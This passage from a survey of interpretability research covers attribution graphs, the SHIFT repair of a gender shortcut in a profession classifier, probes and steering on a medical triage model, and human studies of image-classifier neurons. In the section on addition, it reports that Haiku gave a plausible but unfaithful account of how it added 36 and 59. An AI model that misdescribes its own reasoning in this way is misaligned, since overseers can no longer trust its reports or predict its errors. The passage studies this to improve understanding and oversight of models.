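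The diagram of six groups simplifies the circuit, though. It includes only 23 of the 257 neurons (9%), which the researchers chose because their descriptions made sense. The group names describe the neurons' apparent roles in this prompt more than what activates them. For example, the "Dallas" group consists of one neuron that responds mainly to Houston and another that responds to various places in Texas. One of the three "say Austin" neurons is for words ending in "un".

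### What the transcript leaves out

A transcript of the Dallas question contains only the question and the answer. If a model answered "Houston", an engineer could ask it separately which state Dallas is in and what the capital of Texas is. Correct answers to both would show that the model knows the two facts, but not where it failed to combine them. A circuit might show that the "Texas" neurons were inactive, or that they were active and the "say a capital" neurons were not. The engineer would look for a different fix in each case.

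Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, provide some evidence that the middle step matters for wrong answers. They traced 100 such questions in Gemma 2 2B, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. Doubling the activations of the middle-step features made the correct answer more likely, including on questions the model had got wrong. On those questions, the model seems to have represented the right state or country, but too weakly.

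A graph can also show which parts of a prompt mattered most. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a description of a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that the prompt did not name. These features received their strongest input from the pregnancy features, followed by those for blood pressure. When the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, Haiku suggested asking about appetite instead, which fits a problem with the bile ducts. Haiku also named preeclampsia in the explanation it wrote after its answer, so the graph mainly added the relative weight of the symptoms.

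### The stated method of addition

A model can wrongly explain how it reached an answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59, it correctly answered 95. When they asked how, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The attribution graph instead shows one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out the last digit. The first activates a feature for totals near 92. The second uses a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes totals ending in 5. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95. The researchers found the same features when they traced a bare sum and when they traced the conversation in which Haiku described its method. They suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate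 process.

Haiku's explanation is plausible but not faithful, which matters to someone who wants to predict the model's errors. A person who forgets to carry the 1 will answer 85. A model that combines a rough total with a last digit could also answer 85 if its estimate is too low, but it could answer 105 if its estimate is too high, which a forgotten carry would never produce. This prediction follows from the traced method, though Lindsey and colleagues did not test it.

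The graph also points to side effects that would be hard to predict from Haiku's explanation. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in astronomical tables and academic citations. In one citation, Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. An engineer who altered the original feature to correct an arithmetic error could therefore cause Haiku to put wrong years in citations.

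Arora and colleagues found similar parts among Llama's neurons. They used 10,000 addition problems to look for neurons whose attribution distinguished sums with a particular last digit from the others. For each of the ten digits, they found at least one neuron with an AUROC of 0.9 or above, or 0.1 or below. An AUROC near 0 is as informative as one near 1 because the signal is reversed. They also found neurons for the tens digit and for whether the sum is even or odd.

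### What the scores depend on

The agreement circuit explains why Llama produces "are" rather than "is" in four kinds of sentence, but it doesn't fully explain why Llama produces a verb at all. As with neuron A in the earlier example, averaging has no effect on a neuron that is equally active in every test sentence. The circuit could omit such a neuron without lowering its score, even if Llama needs it to produce a verb. The output measure compares only the two verb forms, so the score could also stay the same if removing the neurons outside the circuit made "of" the most likely next word.

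Arora and colleagues repeated some of their comparisons, ablating with zeros instead of averages. Activations still gave the smallest circuits, and RelP still beat Integrated Gradients. This supports their choice of method, but a circuit's score depends on the kind of ablation.

Averages over inputs can also hide errors. Suppose the full model's lead for the right verb is 4 on each of two sentences, and the lead is 0 with every neuron at its average. If the circuit alone gives a lead of 9 on the first sentence and −1 on the second, its faithfulness is (9 − 1) / (4 + 4) = 1, although it picks the wrong verb for the second. To explain that sentence, a practitioner would need to measure the circuit on it directly. Even then, other circuits may fit the same output equally well, as the XOR networks showed.

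The graphs also leave attention unexplained, because Anthropic's take Haiku's attention patterns as given and RelP holds the attention weights fixed. A graph can therefore show that information about Dallas reached the last word of the prompt, but not why the attention heads attended to "Dallas". If Sandoval is right that the decimal error starts in the attention heads of layer 10, this kind of graph could miss part of the cause. Neuronpedia now offers graphs that include interpretable parts for attention in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and has redone the Dallas example with them.

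### One token at a time

A subject–verb test, a state capital and a two-digit sum each have one short answer, but people responsible for a model often have to explain a whole paragraph of output. Tracing every token of a 200-token reply would produce 200 graphs to read, so in practice analysts have to decide which tokens matter before they start.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes graphs that cover a whole turn of a conversation. In one test, Claude wrote a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) with 12 paragraphs, each containing a different instruction. Claude also wrote eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. For example, one paragraph required step-by-step solutions to maths problems, and its question was "What is 347 multiplied by 28?" Each question raised its paragraph's share of the attribution compared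 with a neutral question. This result is promising, but the prompt was artificial and its instructions were easy to tell apart. With only 12 paragraphs, a developer could also delete them one at a time and see how the reply changes, so a fair test would compare the graphs with that method.

### The cost of reading a graph

Anthropic estimated in 2025 that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts with only tens of words. Patel and colleagues estimated that annotating one graph takes one to two researcher-hours. At that rate, annotating the 200 graphs for a 200-token reply would take 200 to 400 hours.

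Much of this time goes into grouping and naming the parts, and two projects in 2026 automated that step. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) grouped Llama's neurons by which prompt words activated them and which outputs they promoted. Language models then described each group, and simulators scored the descriptions, much as they do for neuron labels. On the capitals task, machine-written descriptions predicted the influence of input words about as well as human ones (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78) and the effects on outputs better (0.81 and 0.65). The researchers still chose the number of groups by hand.

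Patel and colleagues used a simpler method. They gave GPT-5 mini a description of each feature and asked it to form the groups, which cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a larger one. Its groups included one for the middle step in 97 of the 100 capitals questions. In two of the other three, the graph contained suitable features that GPT-5 mini had not grouped.

This is an easy test, because GPT-5 mini saw the question and could have worked out that "Texas" should appear. It was instructed to name groups from the feature descriptions alone, and the steering results show that the groups it found did affect the answers. But the method did worse when the steps were less familiar. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the paths researchers already knew about. An engineer investigating an unexplained error is more likely to face unfamiliar steps than ones like those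 in the Dallas example.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they acknowledged that this was hard to measure precisely. They described their published examples as success cases and said that even these capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model.

At that rate, an engineer with 20 puzzling outputs would get a satisfying graph for about five of them. The number could be lower, because Anthropic's researchers had built the tools and chose their own prompts. It could also be higher with newer methods.

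A failed search is hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a rhyme word that Haiku had chosen before starting the line in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model may have had no feature for the planned word. For the same reason, Lindsey and colleagues warn that failing to find a dangerous mechanism would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

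The 97 out of 100 is for a type of question whose middle step the researchers knew in advance. The nearest later figures, from Patel and colleagues, are for an open-ended search. They automatically annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 select the ten most promising, and found two of those interesting. These figures don't give a success rate, because nobody read the other 990 graphs and a graph can explain an output well without being interesting.

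One of the two graphs was for a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active, although the text had not mentioned water. When the researchers let Gemma continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", and they took the features as a sign of planning. But a "North Fork" is usually a branch of a river, so the same features could have been active only to help produce "Fork". Suppressing them and checking whether "Fork", "River" or both disappeared would help separate the two explanations.

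## Removing a gender shortcut from a classifier that predicts professions

Engineers can also use a circuit to repair a model. If they can tell which parts of the circuit are irrelevant to the task, removing those parts should make the model rely on the right information. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a classifier that used gender as a shortcut to predict people's professions. Its method, SHIFT, raised the classifier's accuracy from 62% to 93% without any new labelled examples.

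### A training set with a perfect shortcut

Bias in Bios is a collection of professional biographies labeled with each person's profession and gender. Marks and colleagues trained their classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could get every training example right by predicting "nurse" for women and "professor" for men.

Nearly all the usual remedies need examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as female professors. The researchers repaired the classifier without such examples. They used a balanced set, with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses, only for testing.

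The classifier was a probe on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. For each biography, the researchers averaged the activations in the model's second-to-last layer over all tokens, then trained the probe on these averages to tell the two professions apart.

### From 67 features to 12

SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies, and keep the most influential ones. Here there were 67.
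2. Inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers read general text that activated the feature most, and checked which words became more or less likely when they ablated it. They judged 55 features irrelevant.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. If necessary, retrain the probe on the same biased biographies.

One feature they removed was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted "husband" and "née". One they kept was active on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

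Setting the gender features to zero makes a probe retrained on biased data less likely to relearn the shortcut. The activations then contain much less information about gender, so the probe has to rely more on the other features.

Marks and colleagues measured these accuracies on the balanced set:

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
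| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Neurons removed instead of features | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Probe trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy is how often the answer matches the person's gender if "nurse" counts as "woman" and "professor" as "man". The ideal is about 50%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

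The first two columns also show where the errors were. Let a be the profession accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and b the accuracy on female professors and male nurses. In the second pair of groups, an answer that is right about profession is always wrong about gender, so

profession accuracy = (a + b) / 2

gender accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2

This gives a = 99.3% and b = 24.5% before any changes, so the original classifier mislabelled about three-quarters of the female professors and male nurses. SHIFT raised b to 84.5%, and retraining raised it to 91.1%.

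### Why single neurons did worse

The researchers also tried SHIFT with neurons instead of features, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. One neuron seemed to be active at the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly in sentences with capital letters or numbers. They could not tell from this whether it had more to do with gender or profession. Machine learning researchers rated the 30 most influential units of each kind for interpretability, and the neurons averaged 36 out of 100, compared with 81.5 for the features.

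The neuron result in the table therefore involves no human judgement. Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to find the 55 neurons that contributed most to gender accuracy, then set each to its average value. Using the balanced set gave this method an advantage that SHIFT didn't have, yet profession accuracy reached only 75.5%. Choosing 55 features in the same way gave 88.5%, the same as choosing features by human judgement, but worst-group accuracy was 62.9%, compared with 76.0% for human judgement.

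A small example shows how removing neurons can fail. Let p be 1 for a nurse and −1 for a professor, let g be 1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and suppose a neuron's activation is p + g. The activation is 2 for female nurses and −2 for male professors, so a classifier trained on those two groups can answer "nurse" whenever it is positive. It is 0 for both male nurses and female professors, so the classifier can't use it to tell them apart. Setting the neuron to zero would make it equally uninformative for everyone. An engineer with a separate feature for g could subtract it and leave p, which gives the right answer for all four groups.

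However, Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single number in the model's attention outputs, MLP outputs or residual stream. On subject–verb agreement, they needed about 1,500 of these units to explain half of Pythia's performance, while fewer than 100 features explained most of it. Arora and colleagues later closed this gap in a larger model.

The choice of unit may also have worsened the neurons' results in the profession test, but the agreement results can't show whether it did. Neither can Cammarata's 90% estimate, because it comes from a model more than 400 times the size of Pythia-70M. The experiment shows that SAE features outperformed one poor choice of unit, but not how they would compare with MLP neurons.

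### What the repair depended on

Marks and colleagues had created the shortcut themselves, so they knew what to look for. SHIFT does not strictly require this knowledge, because someone reading the 67 features might notice the gender words without already suspecting a gender shortcut. The experiment did not test whether someone unaware of the shortcut would find it.

A layperson could also make this judgement, because "née" is clearly irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse. A feature for maternity care would be harder to judge, since it might reflect both a nurse's work and the person's gender. In a medical or financial model, the inspector might need expert knowledge to decide whether a feature is a shortcut or legitimate evidence.

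An inspector can remove only features that the SAE has learned. The SAEs for Pythia left 1% to 15% of the variation in activations unexplained, and part of a shortcut could remain there. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data, where those features were known in advance.

Model size turned out to matter less than one might expect, provided that the engineer retrains the probe. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on two larger models. The table compares profession accuracies on balanced data, and includes a simpler method that describes each biography by its similarity to 20 job-related keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure":

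| Model | Original | SHIFT | SHIFT with retraining | Keywords | Balanced training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 61.9% | 88.5% | 93.1% | 83.3% | 93.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.6% | 72.8% | 94.2% | 90.1% | 95.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.8% | 77.1% | 96.0% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

In the larger models, removing features achieved little until the researchers retrained the probe. SHIFT's lead over the keyword method shrank from 9.8 percentage points in the smallest model to 1.3 in the largest.

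Finally, the researchers needed the balanced set to know that the repair had worked. A company that could test only on male professors and female nurses would, by the calculation above, see measured accuracy fall from 99.3% to 92.5% after SHIFT without retraining. It might well conclude that the repair had damaged the classifier and undo it.

### Deleting the words instead

An ordinary method that takes very little work can also remedy the gender shortcut. The blog post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* deletes gender-related words from the biased biographies and trains a probe on the embeddings of the remaining text, the numbers that represent each token before the model's first layer. The probe was 92.7% accurate on unbiased data, compared with 89% for a probe trained on the original unbiased data. The result comes from a different model and a single random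 seed, and the method worked less well with Pythia's embeddings.

Many features in Marks and colleagues' circuit detect gendered pronouns or names, so removing them does much the same as deleting the words. This weakens the case for SHIFT as a general method. A harder test would use a shortcut that no list of words captures, such as a difference in tone between two groups of writers. However, an engineer must already know the shortcut to delete the right words, while inspecting features might reveal it.

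### An automatic version of the test

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into a test of the SAEs themselves. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, included it in a set of eight measures under the name "spurious correlation removal". In place of a human judge, the test trains a second probe to predict gender, then removes the features that matter most to that probe. The score is

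score = (accuracy after removal − biased accuracy) / (balanced accuracy − biased accuracy)

where balanced accuracy belongs to a probe trained directly on the intended label. A score of 0 means that the removal recovered none of the accuracy lost to the shortcut, and 1 means that it recovered all of it. By this formula, Marks and colleagues' result without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, and their neuron comparison 0.44.

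SAEBench uses four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, where the shortcut is whether the review is positive or negative. Scores can be much lower there. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured an average of 0.17 for a standard Gemma 2 2B SAE after removing 10 features, and 0.35 after removing 500. These scores aren't directly comparable with 0.86, because SAEBench removes features from one layer and Marks and colleagues removed them from across the network. But they are a reason not to expect the professor-and-nurse result everywhere.

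Karvonen and colleagues found that, for most SAE designs, scores fell as the SAE grew. They suspect that larger SAEs split a concept such as gender into many narrower features. If so, removing 20 features would leave more of the shortcut in place, and a person looking for the gender features would have more of them to find.

The test also has problems. Chanin found that some SAEs scored worse the longer they trained. On artificial data, better SAEs tended to score lower when the test removed many features. Chanin concluded that researchers should not use the test to evaluate SAEs, although some still do, as in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026). This criticism applies to rankings of SAEs, not to the original repair, which Marks and colleagues measured directly by the classifier's accuracy.

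### When a simple probe is enough

SAE features have done less well against simple probes on other tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) first thought SAEs were promising for identifying spurious correlations, but then got similar results with simple methods that don't use SAEs. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they say that apparent advantages for SAEs tended to disappear once they had looked hard for a strong alternative.

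Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025, when they tried to detect harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training examples. Ordinary linear probes did better than SAEs and needed little compute. Partly because of this, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

These probes learn from labels for what they have to detect, and the profession classifier had no such labels. Where they exist, SHIFT is unnecessary. The probe trained on balanced biographies was 93.0% accurate, practically the same as SHIFT with retraining, and nobody had to inspect 67 features to build it. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* proposes, as a general rule, that if a problem is easy to elicit and detect, interpretability is unlikely to beat the best ordinary training methods.

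SHIFT is most useful when few biographies separate gender from profession, as those of female professors and male nurses do. That is also when a repair is hardest to check, though a few examples may be enough. With 50 such biographies, an engineer would expect the original classifier to get about 12 right and the version after SHIFT about 42. But the engineer could also add those 50 to the training data, so a fair trial would compare SHIFT with retraining on the same 50 and test both on new biographies.

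## A medical triage model that held the right answer inside and still gave the wrong one

SHIFT repaired the profession classifier by removing information it should not have used. A model can also have the opposite fault, where its activations contain the information it needs but its answer doesn't reflect it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported such a case in medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. They tried four ways of correcting the mistakes by intervening inside the model, and the best corrected about a quarter of the errors.

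### The task and the size of the gap

The models had to decide whether a message or note about a patient contained a clinical hazard and recommend an action, such as calling 911. Of the 400 cases, 144 contained hazards, ranging from severe allergic reactions to unsafe drug combinations. A physician wrote half of the cases, and the rest were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians decided the correct labels.

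Basu and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a general-purpose chat model, and Steerling-8B, which passes its calculations through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts. A program counted a hazard as detected if the model's reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this measure, Steerling detected 51 of 144 hazards (35%) and Qwen detected 65 (45%).

The researchers then trained probes on Qwen's activations, averaged over all input tokens. The best probe, at layer 23, distinguished hazardous cases from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.982. The study's headline gap of 53 percentage points is 98.2 minus 45.1.

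That subtraction mixes two measures. AUROC measures how well a score ranks cases across all thresholds, while 45% is the share of hazards that Qwen caught. Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of the 400 cases correctly, while Qwen's replies were right on 65 hazards and 216 benign cases, or 70%, a gap of 26 points.

Even that gap is partly due to the program that read the replies. The prompt said that a care coordinator had shared the message, so Qwen often gave advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the program didn't recognise. With a refined version of the program, Qwen's detection rate rose to 73%, or 105 hazards, so about 40 of the 79 hazards first counted as missed had been detected.

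The probe's score is also hard to interpret because the physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages. A probe that detected only whether the physician wrote the text, and called every physician-written case a hazard, would be right on 132 + 188 = 320 of the 400 cases (80%). Its AUROC would be (132/144 + 188/256) / 2 = 0.83, without using any medical information.

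The real probe made only about 15 errors, so it must have used more than authorship. But it may have used little more than vocabulary, because the AUROC was already 0.96 at the earliest layer, where the model has done little processing and an average over tokens is close to a tally of the words in the input. The probe shows that Qwen's activations contain enough information to separate these 400 cases, but not that Qwen had identified which patients were in danger.

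### Four attempts at correction

In Steerling, the researchers overwrote the activations of the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. Of the simple settings, zero worked best, which is odd for concepts that are supposed to signal danger. Setting random concepts to zero had much the same effect, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model rather than from the concepts' meanings. Steerling also seems to make little use of its concept layer, since 99.92% of the activations there were below 0.01.

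For the second method, Basu and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 14 of Qwen and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They fixed the top 20 at their average activation in detected hazards, and then at twice that value. Neither setting changed any answers. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the intervention.

The result has other possible explanations. The SAE had 16,384 features but only 62,662 token activations to learn from, fewer than four per feature. About 1,455 features were active on each token, although an SAE's features should rarely be active. The 3,695 hazard features are nearly a quarter of the total, and many of them may respond to the physician's writing style. A fault in the code would also produce an exact zero. To rule this out, the researchers would need to show that changing some feature in the same way alters Qwen's answers.

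The third method began with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at any layer into token scores as if that layer were the last. Words such as "911" and "emergency" ranked below 13,000th on average, even at the final layer and for detected hazards. These low ranks are not very surprising, because the researchers took the reading just before the first word of the reply, and few replies begin with "911". They then subtracted Qwen's average activations on missed hazards from its average on detected hazards, and added the resulting vector to the residual stream at layer 22. The fourth method did almost the same thing at layer 23.

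| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts at zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts at zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, hazard features of the SAE | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, random features of the SAE | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22 vector, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23 vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
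| Qwen, random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23 vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

(The Steerling rows cover only the physician-written hazards.)

The strongest vector raised Qwen's detections from 65 to 80 of the 144 hazards. The researchers ran out of computing time before trying a random vector at strength 10. At strength 5, a random vector did more harm than good, so the strongest vector's gain probably came from its direction.

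It is harder to tell whether triage improved. The counts cover only hazardous cases. A vector that made Qwen recommend urgent care for everyone would correct all 79 misses without turning any correct answer into a miss, so the evaluation should also count new false alarms. The researchers also built the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on. And about half of the misses were errors by the program that read the replies, so some corrections may only have changed the wording from "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor".

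### Readable but unused

A probe can read information that has no influence on a model's answer. Suppose the residual stream contains two numbers, a and b. The first is 1 if a message sounds alarmed and −1 if it sounds calm. The second is 1 if the message describes a hazard and −1 if it doesn't. The rest of the model computes an urgency score of 4a + 0b and recommends urgent care if the score is positive:

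| Message | a | b | Score | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Help! Crushing chest pain!" | 1 | 1 | 4 | urgent |
| "A bit of chest pain since breakfast, no rush" | −1 | 1 | −4 | routine |
| "I need that form TODAY!" | 1 | −1 | 4 | urgent |
| "Please renew my prescription" | −1 | −1 | −4 | routine |

A probe that reads b classifies all four messages correctly, while the model gets two wrong. Raising b from 1 to 100 on the second message does not change the model's answer, because b has a weight of zero. Adding 2 to a corrects that answer, but doing so on every message would also send the last patient to urgent care.

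The model lacks a connection from b to the score. If the score were 4a + 5b, the four scores would be 9, 1, −1 and −9, and all the advice would be right. That change requires altering the model's weights, and Basu and colleagues suggest further training as one possible remedy.

In real models, the readable direction may also overlap with directions that the model does use. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. Liu tried 29 versions of steering on 1,273 test questions, and none reliably improved accuracy.

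This null result is more informative than the one for the triage SAE because the vectors did affect the output. Liu used the same code to steer refusals successfully, and steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers in the runs examined in detail. But the vectors spoiled at least as many answers as they corrected.

About 88% of the failure direction coincided with the general difference between right and wrong answers. Deleting the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while deleting random directions made almost no difference. Liu concludes that the direction is entangled with the reasoning needed to answer, or is a necessary part of it. A small network trained to edit the activations did slightly better than a fixed vector, correcting 140 answers but making 104 correct ones wrong.

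### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers had found a similar mismatch with factual knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts in the language model GPT-J, locating each one with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", but fails if researchers add random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle". They then copy activations from the normal run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, to find which layers restore "Seattle".

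They also rewrote facts with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model places a Madrid university in Sweden, for instance. The edits did not work best in the layers that tracing identified, as would be expected if tracing shows where a fact is stored. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

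One reason is that ROME worked at nearly every layer Hase and colleagues tried, with average scores above 96% at all but the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for other editing methods and other measures of success. They suggest that an edit to one layer can override the contributions of several others. If so, a successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer, just as zeroing the Bible-verse neurons didn't prove why Llama got decimals wrong.

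### Reading compared with steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared reading and steering over hundreds of concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each method had to detect a concept in text, and then make the model work the concept into its replies to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read as fluent text (f). The overall score is

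score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

and is 0 if any rating is 0. A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while one that repeats the concept and ignores the instruction scores 0. The table gives averages over four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
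| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by how well it detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but not steering. A simple count of words, which uses nothing from inside the model, reached a detection AUROC of 0.914. A high AUROC can therefore be easy to get, and it may have been in the triage study.

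The low steering score for SAEs was partly due to how the researchers chose and used the features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several subjects, the features did about as well as *AxBench*'s LoRA result, though worse than prompting. But they kept only the best-matching features, at most 50 from each forum, so an engineer who needs to repair a particular fault may not find a good feature for it.

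Even a feature with a suitable label can behave unexpectedly. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Some features worked well. Strengthening a coffee feature changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. But another, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin", apparently because both words contain the token "coff". Suppressing it in a sentence about a funeral made the model avoid "coffin" and use words like "casket".

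The strength of the change also mattered. When Ronge and colleagues slightly strengthened a tennis feature, the model's answer about its favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and getting tennis took twice the strength. Steering in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, while steering in late layers often had little effect. These selected examples don't give a failure rate, but they show that an engineer has to test each combination of feature, layer and strength on the actual task, including on inputs that the change shouldn't affect.

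### Larger models and a warning light

The triage study tested two models of about 8 billion parameters, used an SAE trained on very little data, and changed the models only while they were running. Its results don't rule out better corrections in other models or with other methods. Larger models may also have less to correct.

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), which compared models on cancer treatment decisions, found that in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, a model's written reasoning mentioned the correct next step but its final decision didn't follow it. This gap isn't comparable with the triage gap, because it is measured from what the models wrote, which anyone can read, rather than from their activations. A small gap also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap only because it committed to an action more readily,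 and the action was often wrong.

Another reply is that a readable signal can be useful even if it can't repair the answer. Basu and colleagues propose using a probe as a separate monitor that flags cases for a person to review. Orgad and colleagues count deciding whether to trust an answer or pass it to someone else among the practical uses of interpretability. The model doesn't need to use the information for this, as long as the probe reads it reliably. In the example above, a clinic could act on b directly and ignore the model's advice.

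Liu tested a probe in this role, and it predicted whether Llama's answers to the test questions were correct with an AUROC of only 0.610. Even so, keeping the 60% of answers that the probe rated highest raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. Methods that use only the model's outputs did about as well. Asking Llama to state its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.635, although the changed prompt made its answers less accurate. Taking the most common of ten answers gave 72.7% accuracy without leaving out any questions, but took ten times as much computation.

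The triage probe looks much stronger, but a clinic would need to test it on real messages. The study had only 12 real hazards. Even if the probe caught all 12, the formula applied earlier to Sandoval's repeated trials would put the lower limit of its detection rate at 78%, so it could still miss about one hazard in five. A fair trial would use many more real hazards and compare the probe with an ordinary text classifier trained on the same labels. If the classifier did as well, the clinic could get the same warning without access to the model's activations.

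## People debugging image classifiers with neurons and features

In most of the cases so far, the researchers who built a tool also used it, and they judged whether it worked by a score such as accuracy or AUROC. Other people may misread the same tool, ignore it or trust it too much. Image classifiers are convenient for studying how people use these tools because researchers can use a set of pictures to show participants what a neuron responds to.

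### Recognising what a neuron responds to

People can't use a neuron to explain a mistake unless they recognise what it responds to. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested whether 22 participants could recognise this for neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier. For each neuron, participants saw two rows of pictures, one sorted by the neuron's activation and the other shuffled, and had to pick the row that changed coherently from left to right. Guessing would give the right answer about half the time.

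Participants did the same for principal components, which are the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. In every layer, they did better on average with principal components than with neurons.

Dey and colleagues also measured how much of a layer's activity each kind of unit covers. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, 42 principal components account for 80% of the variance, while reaching the same share takes 2,782 neurons. Principal components need fewer units by definition, because the method picks the directions with the most variance. For example, if two neurons each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the direction in which they rise together has a variance of 1.9 out of a total of 2. That one component covers 95% of the variance, while either neuron covers 50%. Ablation gives better evidence that the components matter to the output. In most layers,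 removing the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons.

Neurons are still easier to interpret than arbitrary directions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) randomly rotated the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit mixed many neurons. Together, the new units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original neurons did.

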